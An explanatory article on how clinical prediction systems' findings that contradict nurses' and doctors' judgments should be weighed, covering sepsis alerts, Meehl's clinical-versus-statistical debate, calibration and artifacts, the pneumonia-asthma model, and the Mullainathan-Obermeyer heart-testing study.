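# How AI should present findings that contradict experienced practitioners' priorities

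## When a system and an experienced practitioner disagree

Hospitals, police forces and child-protection agencies use predictive software to help decide who or what gets attention first. The software uses records (vital signs, past crimes, earlier reports about a family) to produce a warning, a risk score or a ranked list. Practitioners already have their own judgments about which patient, street or family should come first when time is short. A contrary finding is a conclusion of the system that would change those judgments if the practitioner accepted it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert or a formula predicts better, and their results still frame the newer question of how software should present such a finding to an experienced person.

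Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) gives nurse Adam Hart's side of a disagreement over a sepsis alert. A few years ago, Hart was helping out in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large amount of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without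 adding volume. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* instead reports that the remedy was a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital did not comment on the case.

Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, though she may well have. The alert could have been right about the infection and Hart right about the fluids, because a system can contradict a practitioner about a fact (this patient has sepsis), a ranking (this patient comes before those) or a treatment (this patient needs fluids now). In Henderson, a single flag and the protocol behind it combined all three.

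Disagreements over facts, rankings and treatments call for different evidence. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, disputed an alert that marked one of her patients as septic because she was sure the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* adds that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert. Tests and time can usually settle a factual dispute like that. A ranking is harder to check because it can be bad even when every statement in it is true. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one, which pulled them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Even if all those alerts had been correct,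 some of the patients left waiting might have gained more from a nurse's time. Judging a ranking requires outcomes for many cases and some idea of what attention achieves in each. A recommendation to treat requires evidence of how the treatment affects similar patients, which a prediction of who is infected does not provide.

### Four outcomes

In any disagreement, the system is either right or wrong, and the practitioner either defers to it or keeps their own judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) names the four combinations as follows.

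| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Practitioner yields** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| **Practitioner holds (an override)** | Detrimental overriding | Corrective overriding |

Detrimental adherence includes automation bias, in which people follow a system's output even though their own information should have led them to reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls following incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

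Uptake, the extent to which practitioners change what they do after seeing a finding, does not measure that ability. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, 75 of them right. One practitioner follows 60 pieces, all of them right, and overrides the other 40. That practitioner makes 85 correct decisions, 60 by following right advice and 25 by overriding wrong advice. A second practitioner also follows 60 pieces but picks them blindly, 45 right and 15 wrong, and makes only 55 correct decisions, 45 by following right advice and 10 by overriding wrong advice. Uptake is 60 percent in both cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that any test of people working with AI must measure both how well they catch its errors and how well they leave its correct output alone.

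Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was correct. Participants who could see the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who could see them conflict behaved no differently from those who saw only the combined advice. Judged by uptake alone, the new display would have looked like a success. Accuracy can mislead in the same way, because when most of the advice is right, people who follow all of it more often will score better without getting better at spotting the bad advice. The participants were lay people and the stakes were low, so the size of the effect is weak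 evidence about nurses, but uptake and accuracy can mislead in studies of nurses too.

If a nurse and a system agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the nurse relied on the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore describes a method that records the person's judgment before showing the advice, and counts only the cases where the judgment and the advice differed. Many hospital records don't include that first judgment, so override rates calculated from them are hard to interpret.

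### When experience deserves weight

Hart had a good reason, but experienced people can also be confidently wrong. How hard a system should press its finding depends partly on whether the practitioner is more likely to have a good reason or to be mistaken. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has learned. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback.

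Nurses in neonatal intensive care met these conditions. Some could tell which infants were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula based on the textbooks of the time would not have included these cues.

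As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could predict how the candidate would do. He remained confident even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. Feedback can also mislead when it is quick and plentiful. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

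Practitioners can be expert at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that sorted professions by whether experience brought real skill, and nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and poor at others. A nurse finds out within hours or days whether a patient got worse, but a social worker who closes a report on a family may never learn what a visit would have uncovered. Police officers, who attend only some of the crimes in their area, know its worst streets poorly. The same person can therefore deserve a good deal of trust about the case at hand and much less about how all the cases rank against one another. Kahneman and Klein also find that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so a practitioner's certainty does not help to show which of their judgments deserve trust.

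### Formulas against experts

Psychologists call a forecast "clinical" when an expert combines the information informally and "statistical" or "mechanical" when a fixed rule does so. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which covers about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost all of the studies, although the formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

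*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest of these studies, which is fairly typical of them. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also had two prison psychiatrists judge the men. The first was right for 85 percent of the men expected to keep their parole and 30 percent of those expected to violate it. The second was right for 80 and 51 percent, and Burgess's sum for 86 and 51 percent. The sum only matched the better psychiatrist on each count, but neither psychiatrist was the better one on both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum covered every man.

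*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later found the same pattern on a larger scale. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 percent. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the mechanical method did better in 63 of the studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65, nearly half, showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein add that most of the studies involved weak cues and noisy outcomes. The formulas were often wrong there too, though less often than the clinicians, and the studies do not show clinicians missing a strong cue that an algorithm used.

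Much of the advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same rule to every case.

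Recht argues that the formula's victory follows almost by definition from how Meehl keeps score. Forecasts count only on average, and cases with identical records count as identical. Take the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), for which lower is better. In a group of people with identical records, a fraction q of whom have the event, the average score is

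q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p = q. The best possible forecast is the group's own rate, which is what a statistical table supplies, provided that the future resembles the past. Suppose that 30 percent of a group relapse. Stating 30 percent for everyone scores 0.21. A clinician who states 50 percent for half the group and 10 percent for the other half, on a hunch with nothing behind it, scores 0.25. But if the hunch is sound, so that one half really does relapse at 50 percent and the other at 10, the clinician scores 0.17 and beats the table. Everything turns on whether the clinician knows something that is not in the records.

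### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should override a statistical forecast. A table gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for the injury, so anyone who knows about it should lower the forecast to nearly zero.

The dialysis catheter in Henderson was a broken leg for the decision about fluids, and Beebe believed her patient's leukemia was one for the diagnosis. Such facts will keep turning up. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, pointed out to Scientific American that the models mostly use electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

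A practitioner who dislikes a finding can point to some unusual fact in almost any case as a reason to override it. Meehl proposed checking how often the clinician has been right when saying that a case is different. If the statistical table still does better, "we would be well advised to ignore him." This seems like the right policy for a hospital, but only if it has logged its overrides for years.

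 (Correction: that last sentence is garbled and should read "As a policy, this works only in a hospital that logs its overrides and what came of them.")

When a practitioner has one patient and a few minutes, as Hart did, it is useful to ask whether the practitioner can name the fact behind the disagreement, whether its effect is well understood, and whether the system has already considered it. A dialysis catheter is easy to name, and its effect is well understood. Beebe describes another kind of warning, "I don't feel right about this patient", which names no fact, but the neonatal nurses could not name their cues either. A system can also use such unease as an input. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) describes CONCERN, a warning system that looks for patients at risk in the patterns of nurses' charting. A score alone doesn't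 show whether the system has already considered the fact. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine-learning and healthcare lab at Johns Hopkins, wants alerts to identify the signals that triggered them, which would at least let a practitioner check whether the fact is among them.

### Calibration, discrimination and artifacts

A formula can also make errors with the data it does have, and the usual measures of quality catch only some of them. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 20 percent chance of getting worse. If about 20 of them do, the system is well calibrated at that level, meaning its stated probability matches the observed frequency. Discrimination is its ability to rank patients who will get worse above those who will not. The common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets worse scores higher than a randomly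 chosen patient who does not. With two patients who get worse and three who do not, a system that orders five of the six pairs correctly has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. If a fifth of a ward gets worse, a system that gives every patient 20 percent has perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5, so it is useless for deciding whom to see first. A system that gives 90 percent to everyone who gets worse and 80 percent to everyone else has a perfect AUC but badly wrong probabilities. A nurse choosing which patient to see next needs discrimination, while a doctor deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify a dangerous drug also needs calibration.

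A data artifact is a pattern that comes from how people made the records rather than from what the records are meant to describe. For example, two wards might each have 100 patients and 10 falls a month, but staff on the first record every fall while staff on the second record only half. A system that learns from these records will give patients a monthly risk of 10 percent on the first ward and 5 percent on the second, and will send help to the first ward because its records are more complete. Recorded falls are a proxy label here, a stand-in for the outcome people care about. A calibration check against those records won't reveal the error, because the forecasts match the records exactly.

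### How far a flag should move an expert

Practitioners seldom know whether a finding is an artifact, but they can allow for the possibility. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference allowing for it makes. The figures here are invented.

Suppose an expert gives a case a 10 percent chance of being high-risk, and the system flags 90 percent of high-risk cases and 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 such cases, the system would flag 90 of the 100 that are high-risk and 90 of the 900 that are not. Half of the 180 flagged cases are high-risk, so a flag should raise the expert's estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent.

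Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the flag is an artifact, which goes off half the time whatever the truth. In 700 of the 1,000 cases the flag works as described, and it marks 63 of the 70 high-risk cases and 63 of the 630 others. In the remaining 300 it marks 15 of the 30 high-risk cases and 135 of the 270 others. That makes 276 flags, 78 of them on high-risk cases:

78 / 276 ≈ 28 percent

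The artifact goes off more often than the working flag does, so seeing a flag makes an artifact more likely. Of the 276 flags, 150 are artifacts, which raises the chance of an artifact from 30 percent to 54 percent. The shortcut of going 70 percent of the way from 10 percent to 50 percent gives 38 percent, which is too high because it ignores this increase.

At 28 percent, the case is still almost three times as likely to be high-risk as the expert first thought. That would normally justify a second look, which takes little effort, but might not justify a treatment that could do serious harm. The calculation also assumes that the flag adds new information. If the expert already considered the low blood pressure that triggered the flag when estimating 10 percent, the calculation counts the same evidence twice, and the right answer is below 28 percent.

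## Two rankings of hospital patients that contradicted doctors, one false and one sound

The last calculation assumed that an expert could estimate the chance that a flag is an artifact. In practice, someone has to investigate, and two hospital cases show what that involves. In the 1990s, models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew the opposite was true. Later, a model rated many emergency patients as likely to have a blocked heart artery, although their doctors had not tested them. Following the asthma ranking would have endangered patients. The heart ranking was sound, although its probabilities were too high.

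### Asthma as a sign of safety

The pneumonia models came from a project in Pittsburgh that aimed to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11 percent of these patients died in the hospital. The models used 46 facts from the start of each stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained them on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

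*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program but does not print the asthma rule, so the evidence that the project found it comes from the 2015 paper. That account is credible because Rich Caruana had worked on the project, and he and his colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients.

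The pattern was a result of effective treatment. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The database recorded whether a patient had asthma and whether the patient survived, but none of the 46 variables described the treatment in between. Any model built to predict survival from these records would therefore associate asthma with survival.

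Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients without asthma, of whom 110 died, and 100 with asthma, of whom 6 died. All the asthma patients went to intensive care, and 25 of them would have died if they had stayed at home. A model trained on these records gives a patient with asthma a 6 percent risk of death, which is accurate only while such patients keep going to intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 7 percent, it sends home all the asthma patients, and 25 of every 100 die instead of 6.

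The usual accuracy tests cannot reveal this. The researchers tested their models on a random 30 percent of the same database, and those patients had received the same kind of care as the rest. In the invented example, 6 percent of the asthma patients in the test set also die, so the 6 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is about 0.06. A forecast of 25 percent, the risk an admitting doctor needs to know about, scores about 0.09. The dangerous forecast gets the better (lower) score, and more data from the same hospitals would not change that.

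The real test results didn't reveal a problem either. Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients the models ranked as safest, fewer than 1.5 percent had died, and the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

### What a readable model added

People noticed the asthma rule because they could read it. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The networks had surely picked up the same pattern, but nobody could find it in hundreds of numerical weights. The team knew how to fix the asthma problem, for example by deleting the variable, but decided not to use the networks on patients because it could not tell what else needed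 fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective and recommended against admitting them.

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that is a plain sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + a term for each variable + terms for a few pairs of variables

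The log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent, and a term of +1 would raise that to about 23 percent. Each term can go on a graph, so a doctor can see how much each fact about a patient raises or lowers the predicted risk. This readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method whose results are hard to read.

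The graph for asthma showed lower risk, and an expert could delete the term or redraw its graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care, but they want someone to investigate before the terms are changed.

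That caution is right, because a graph of a real discovery can look just as odd. A doctor trained on adults might have deleted some of the neonatal nurses' cues from a model. Readers could dismiss the asthma term only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and that hospitals treat it aggressively, neither of which was in the model. An expert can use a readable model to spot an odd pattern, but still has to find out why the pattern is there.

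Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, object that editing the asthma term does not correct the real error. The researchers could estimate from the data how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it. Cooper and colleagues had said they were assuming the two probabilities would be similar for patients at very low risk. They were not similar for asthma patients, and changing a weight by hand does not show how likely those patients are to survive without hospital care. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give these patients an estimated risk of about 11 percent, still less than half of their risk at home.

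The objection seems correct, and Caruana (2022) makes a similar point in slides for a talk. He calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

The wording of the result also made the mistake easier to make. Ambrosino and colleagues explained that their rules predicted a low risk of death among hospital inpatients, then shortened this to "low risk" for the rest of the paper. A doctor who sees "low risk" on a screen cannot tell that the prediction depends on the patient being admitted. "Low risk if admitted and treated as usual" is longer, but it would at least make a doctor wonder what the usual treatment is.

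The project had hoped to run a clinical trial, which might have caught the error, but only after some asthma patients had been harmed. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later used better data. Its 2,287 patients included people treated at home, and it counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes, along with deaths, so a patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure no longer appeared to be low-risk.

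The 2005 study still did not settle the question about home treatment. Its best model would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home only 280. At least 114 of the 394 had therefore been in the hospital, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home. Their estimate of a national saving of about $1.5 billion a year rested partly on that assumption. They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a mortality forecast reduced the use of hospital resources. Such forecasts can be useful, but showing this requires evidence about the decision itself.

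### Untested patients with dangerous hearts

An emergency doctor who suspects a blocked coronary artery can order a stress test or send the patient for catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries to look for the blockage. These tests cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and catheterization can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but missing a blockage can be fatal. Symptoms are a limited guide, because nausea or a squeezing feeling in the chest can also come from acid reflux.

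Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model to predict whether a heart test would lead to treatment with a stent or bypass surgery. The model used 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit, and they checked it on patients who were not in the training data. Doctors had ordered tests in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of the tested patients went on to treatment.

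Many of the tests were a poor use of money. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1 percent received treatment, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained in the lowest-risk fifth and $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. By their estimate, 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common threshold for cost-effectiveness, even though the average was about $90,000.

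This half of the finding is fairly easy to check, because every patient in it had a test. The other half was more surprising, because doctors had tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group. Either the doctors were missing patients in danger or they had information that the model lacked.

### The missing test results

The selective-labels problem arises when outcomes are known only for the cases that people chose to test, search or investigate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 patients have identical records. The doctor tests the 40 who look gray and sweaty, and 16 of them have a blockage. A model trained on those results gives all 100 patients a 40 percent risk. But the 60 untested patients looked well, and only 3 of them, or 5 percent, have a blockage. The model's figure for them is eight times too high, and nobody can detect the error from test results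 because these patients were never tested.

If the model's predictions at the hospital had been right, testing the high-risk untested patients in the evaluation data would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausibly large. They then added electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for patients who had them. Doctors had seen these recordings, but the original model had not been given them. The predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of the patients, including every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had relevant information that the model lacked, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

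Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, then looked at what had happened to them, rather than treating the predictions as the truth and marking the doctors against them. An untreated blockage tends to become apparent, so they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart attack in the 30 days after each visit. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is 2 percent.

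Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1 percent had an event, so testing everyone would have made no sense. The rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group and 6.8 percent in the next. Together, these two groups make up about 0.9 percent of the untested. If doctors had left these patients untested because they could see that the patients were safe, the rates should have been low. Both rates are probably underestimates, since the study could count events other than deaths only if the patient came back to the same health system.

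The doctors might still have recognized the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. But the untested patients whom the model flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the 57.8 of the tested patients and about ten years younger than patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked at high-risk patients who had not had an ECG. Doctors who even slightly suspect a heart problem will order one, because it is cheap and harmless even for somebody too frail for surgery. In this group, 4.3 percent had an event within 30 days, compared with 7.5 percent when patients with an ECG were included. The difference suggests that some of the decisions not to test were informed. But the rate was still twice the guideline threshold in patients whose doctors had apparently not considered the heart at all.

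### Luck of the shift

High event rates show that these patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts that tested more readily with shifts that tested less. Shifts may differ because, for example, one triage nurse notices that a patient is sweating and tells the doctor, while another does not. Patients do not choose who is on duty, so if the comparison accounts for the hour, the day of the week and the time of year, similar patients should arrive on high-testing and low-testing shifts. A difference in their later health can then show what the extra tests achieved.

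The extra tests made no detectable difference for patients as a whole. But for the fifth of patients at highest risk, arriving on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest-testing ones reduced the chance of dying within a year by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a third. This benefit didn't show up in the overall average because most patients were at low risk and had little to gain.

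This is good evidence if the patients were similar and the shift affected survival only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no significant differences in the patients' age, sex, income or risk factors for heart disease, and only a tiny difference in predicted risk. The second assumption could be wrong because a team that orders more tests may also be more attentive in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better overall care should have helped low-risk patients too, and it did not. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since the sickest patients may have the most to gain from an attentive team.

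The size of the problem is much less certain than its existence. Depending on the assumptions, the number of additional tests worth doing ranges from 16 percent to almost 100 percent of the number that doctors already do. The shift comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients and again found both too much testing and too little. But Medicare's insurance claims contain no ECGs or arrival times, so they could not repeat the most convincing checks. They describe their case as the strongest possible without a randomized trial. They also did not show the predictions to doctors, so the study provides no evidence about whether doctors would use them.

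### What the doctors were getting wrong

The study also suggests why the doctors went wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built increasingly complex models to see which best matched the doctors' choices. The best match used 49 variables, whereas the best predictor of actual test results used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49. They seem to have tracked a few dozen good signs and missed many weak ones that add up.

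The doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. At the same predicted risk, a patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than one without. Chest pain does indicate a higher risk, but not as much higher as the doctors' decisions implied. They gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs, which are tedious to read through. The statistical model did better because it was more complicated than a busy person can manage, whereas in older research comparing formulas with experts, the formula usually did better because it was simple and consistent.

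Telling doctors to order fewer tests would not have solved the problem, because the lowest-testing shifts tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones. They tested 0.4 percent of low-risk patients, compared with 3.0 percent on the highest-testing shifts, and 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 percent. Doctors with more years of experience matched their tests to risk somewhat better, although the data cannot show that experience was the reason. To be useful, a finding that contradicts doctors would have to identify particular patients. It would be most valuable for patients without chest pain, where doctors are also most likely to find it strange.

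### Cost in place of need

Artifacts in medical records can also come from unequal spending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

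The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still produced this ranking. Comparing the illnesses, rather than the costs, of patients with the same score revealed the problem. A doctor who disagreed with the software about a particular patient might well have been right, but the pattern would have been hard to see one patient at a time.

### Models that pick up the clinician's own suspicion

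A model's finding can also look like a discovery when it reflects something clinicians already suspect. Hospitals collect most routine blood samples early in the morning, so a test at three in the afternoon or in the middle of the night often means that somebody was worried. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of an order predicts death, in some cases better than the test's result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) had found in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* that the timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of 174 tests.

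Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, took the idea further with data on 42.9 million hospital admissions. They gave their models only administrative information, including first-day charges, which reflect clinicians' decisions. The models predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that used full medical records. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model has found anything clinicians missed, though this result does not prove that the full-record models were merely reproducing clinicians' judgments.

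The same doubt applies to the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that it did little better than chance when they counted only the scores from before clinicians began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. The model's accuracy also dropped at new hospitals, which Lasko and colleagues attribute partly to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data.

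Lasko and colleagues do not consider it cheating for a model to use such clues. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why. Using them is fair if the aim is the best possible prediction, but it is a problem if a nurse treats the alert as a second opinion, because the alert may reflect only the nurse's own worry or a colleague's. The same evidence then counts twice, as in the earlier low blood pressure example. It would help to test such a model only on data from before the first order that shows a clinician was suspicious, and to tell the user which signals came from measurements and which from clinicians' decisions.

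### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the asthma case, a hospital that acted on the ranking would eventually have discovered the error, because patients ranked as safe would have died at home. Some bad rankings produce no such evidence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses models whose use harms patients while their predictions still look accurate. The physician who spread typhoid while checking for it had the same problem, and police patrol data can contain a similar feedback loop.

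In an invented example, a hospital treats 100 patients with one type of tumor and 100 with another. With treatment, 40 patients in the first group die and 20 in the second. A model correctly ranks the first group as higher risk, and its AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is 0.62. Doctors then stop treating the first group because they decide that an exhausting treatment is not worth it for patients with such poor prospects. Now 70 of that group die. The model's AUC improves to 0.75 because the two groups have become easier to tell apart, even though 30 more patients have died.

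Calibration would reveal the change at first, since the model predicted 40 deaths and there were 70. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 70, and both measures will look good. The records will also seem to confirm that these patients have poor prospects. To find the error, someone has to compare the patients' outcomes with and without the treatment, because an accuracy check on current patients cannot reveal it.

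### How to tell the two rankings apart

The asthma and heart rankings both contradicted doctors, both came from models that predicted well on new patients from the same source, and both relied on data shaped by the doctors' own decisions. A hospital that always trusted accurate models over its doctors, or always did the reverse, would have been wrong about one of the two rankings.

Telling the two rankings apart starts with what doctors would do if they followed each one. Following the asthma ranking would have meant sending patients home, so the relevant evidence was how asthma patients do at home, and a database of hospital inpatients had none. Following the heart ranking would have meant testing people who had not been tested, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see what happened to those people. The asthma researchers could in principle have followed asthma patients whom doctors had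 treated at home, but doctors would probably have sent home the mildest cases, which would make home look safer than it is. Treatment decisions usually have this problem. Differences between shifts or hospitals are useful because they can separate the effect of the care from the reasons for giving it.

Easier checks should come first. Somebody could have asked a lung specialist what happens to asthma patients who arrive with pneumonia, or counted how many went to intensive care. Either would have explained the pattern in an afternoon. For the heart ranking, the equivalent check was to ask what information doctors had that the model lacked, and then to add the ECGs. That check supported the ranking but not the probabilities.

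The model's raw probability for an untested patient would have been wrong, and a doctor who had looked at the ECG might have had good reason to dismiss it. A screen should instead show the more modest finding the study supports, that among patients in the highest-risk group who left without a test, about one in six had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Doctors could also check this finding against later cases.

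## Sepsis treatment: advice to depart from usual practice

The heart ranking selected patients for testing, and a test soon shows whether a patient has a blockage. Treatment advice is harder to check because each patient gets only one course of treatment, and nobody sees how another would have gone. Sepsis, the condition behind the disputed alerts in Nevada and California, is an example. Researchers have built several systems that learn from old records how to treat it, and the systems often recommend treatment that differs from usual practice. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that none of these systems has entered medical practice, partly because of worries about bias.

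### Fluids or vasopressors

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, which was Adam Hart's worry in Henderson, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Heart failure or kidney injury can limit the use of both treatments, which makes the choice harder.

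The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) suggest at least 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two liters for a 70-kilogram adult. If blood pressure stays low, vasopressors come next. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the amount of fluid and very low for the order of the two treatments. A doctor therefore can't dismiss an AI system's advice just because it departs from usual practice. But AI systems learn from records of the same uncertain practice, so they need good evidence of their own.

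### Learning a policy from old records

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding good sequences of decisions from their eventual results. A program can learn a board game by trying bad moves and losing, but nobody would let one try out treatments on patients with sepsis, so researchers use records of what doctors did. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician.

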